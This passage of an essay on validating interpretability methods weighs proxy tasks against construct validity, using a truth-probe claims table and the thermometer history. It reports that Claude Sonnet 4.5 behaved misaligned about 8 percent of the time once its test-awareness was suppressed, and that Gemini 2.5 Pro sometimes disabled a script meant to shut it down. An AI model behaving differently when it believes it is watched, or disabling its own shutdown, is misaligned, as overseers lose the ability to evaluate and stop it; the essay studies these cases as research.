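Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind would avoid much of this trouble by judging methods on well-chosen proxy tasks. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests but had become much better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8 percent of the time. The team could therefore tell that the original result was misleading without a full account of how the model recognizes tests.

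The position is closer to construct validity than it sounds. Nanda and colleagues accept a proxy task only if success on it would make them more confident of progress toward the real goal, and they urge researchers to keep looking for ways the two could diverge. They also allow tasks that concern understanding, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers secretly trained into a model, or testing a prediction that follows from an explanation. By their account, Lindsey relies less on tasks and uses them mostly to check findings at the end of an open-ended investigation.

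Joshi and colleagues object that this approach assumes what it is meant to avoid, because a proxy score is informative only if the task has already ruled out rival internal explanations. They argue that probes on autoencoder features failed on unfamiliar data because the training data had not determined which features should generalize. A researcher who checks for this beforehand knows where to expect a failure.

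König and colleagues describe a proxy that misled people in practice. To test whether a model leaks private training examples, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on those examples for several passes, because training one from scratch costs too much. But repetition increases leakage, whereas a model that sees an example once, early in training, typically forgets it quickly. The proxy therefore tends to exaggerate the risk, and developers may sacrifice performance to prevent leaks that would not have happened.

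These arguments show that a proxy needs checking, which Nanda and colleagues already accept, but not that every useful method must first identify a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues do not require that either. They suggest that detecting a concept needs only a representation that linearly separates inputs with the concept from those without it, that steering needs the right subspace, and that editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within that subspace. They also admit that the guarantees they most want are exceptionally difficult to obtain.

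Kane's rule that more ambitious claims need more support offers a middle position. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that "validity" confuses two concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Messick kept both under one name, but he too noted that general evidence about a score's meaning may not show that the test is relevant and useful in a particular setting. Claims about a truth probe might need the following support.

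| Claim | Main assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags false answers well enough for a current product | The test answers resemble the answers in use | Accuracy on fresh, correctly labelled answers from the product, checked again as its use changes |
| The probe will keep working on new topics and prompts | It does not rely on something that merely accompanies falsehood in the test data | Tests that separate falsehood from whatever usually accompanies it |
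| The probe reads the representation that the model uses to judge truth | The model's judgments depend on what the probe detects | Those tests, and interventions with equally good edits elsewhere as controls |

The same distinction applies to the result on Sonnet 4.5. To show that recognizing tests had hidden some misbehavior, researchers need a control, such as evidence that random vectors of the same size do not raise the rate as much. They could treat 8 percent as the rate in ordinary use only if they assumed that the vector removed only awareness of being tested. That assumption is risky because Noël found that such directions depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

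Another of Nanda and colleagues' examples shows that a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is poorly supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown takes absolute priority, it always complied. A test on similar prompts is almost enough to show that the fix works, but the explanation needs more evidence, because a clear instruction might also change the behavior of a model that had understood the original request and chosen to prioritize the math.

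A rough proxy can still be a reasonable place to start. Cronbach and Meehl use the history of temperature to describe how a measure can outgrow its first criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took an interest in the height of a column of mercury because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The thermometer then turned out to be better than touch. Different observers got the same readings, and samples of one material melted at almost the same temperature. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands, and people stopped using touch as the standard. Proxy tasks could serve as a first criterion for interpretability methods in the same way, as long as researchers also record results that the proxy score does not cover. They would need those results to decide which to trust when a method and the proxy disagree, just as the melting points gave people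 a reason to trust the thermometer over touch.
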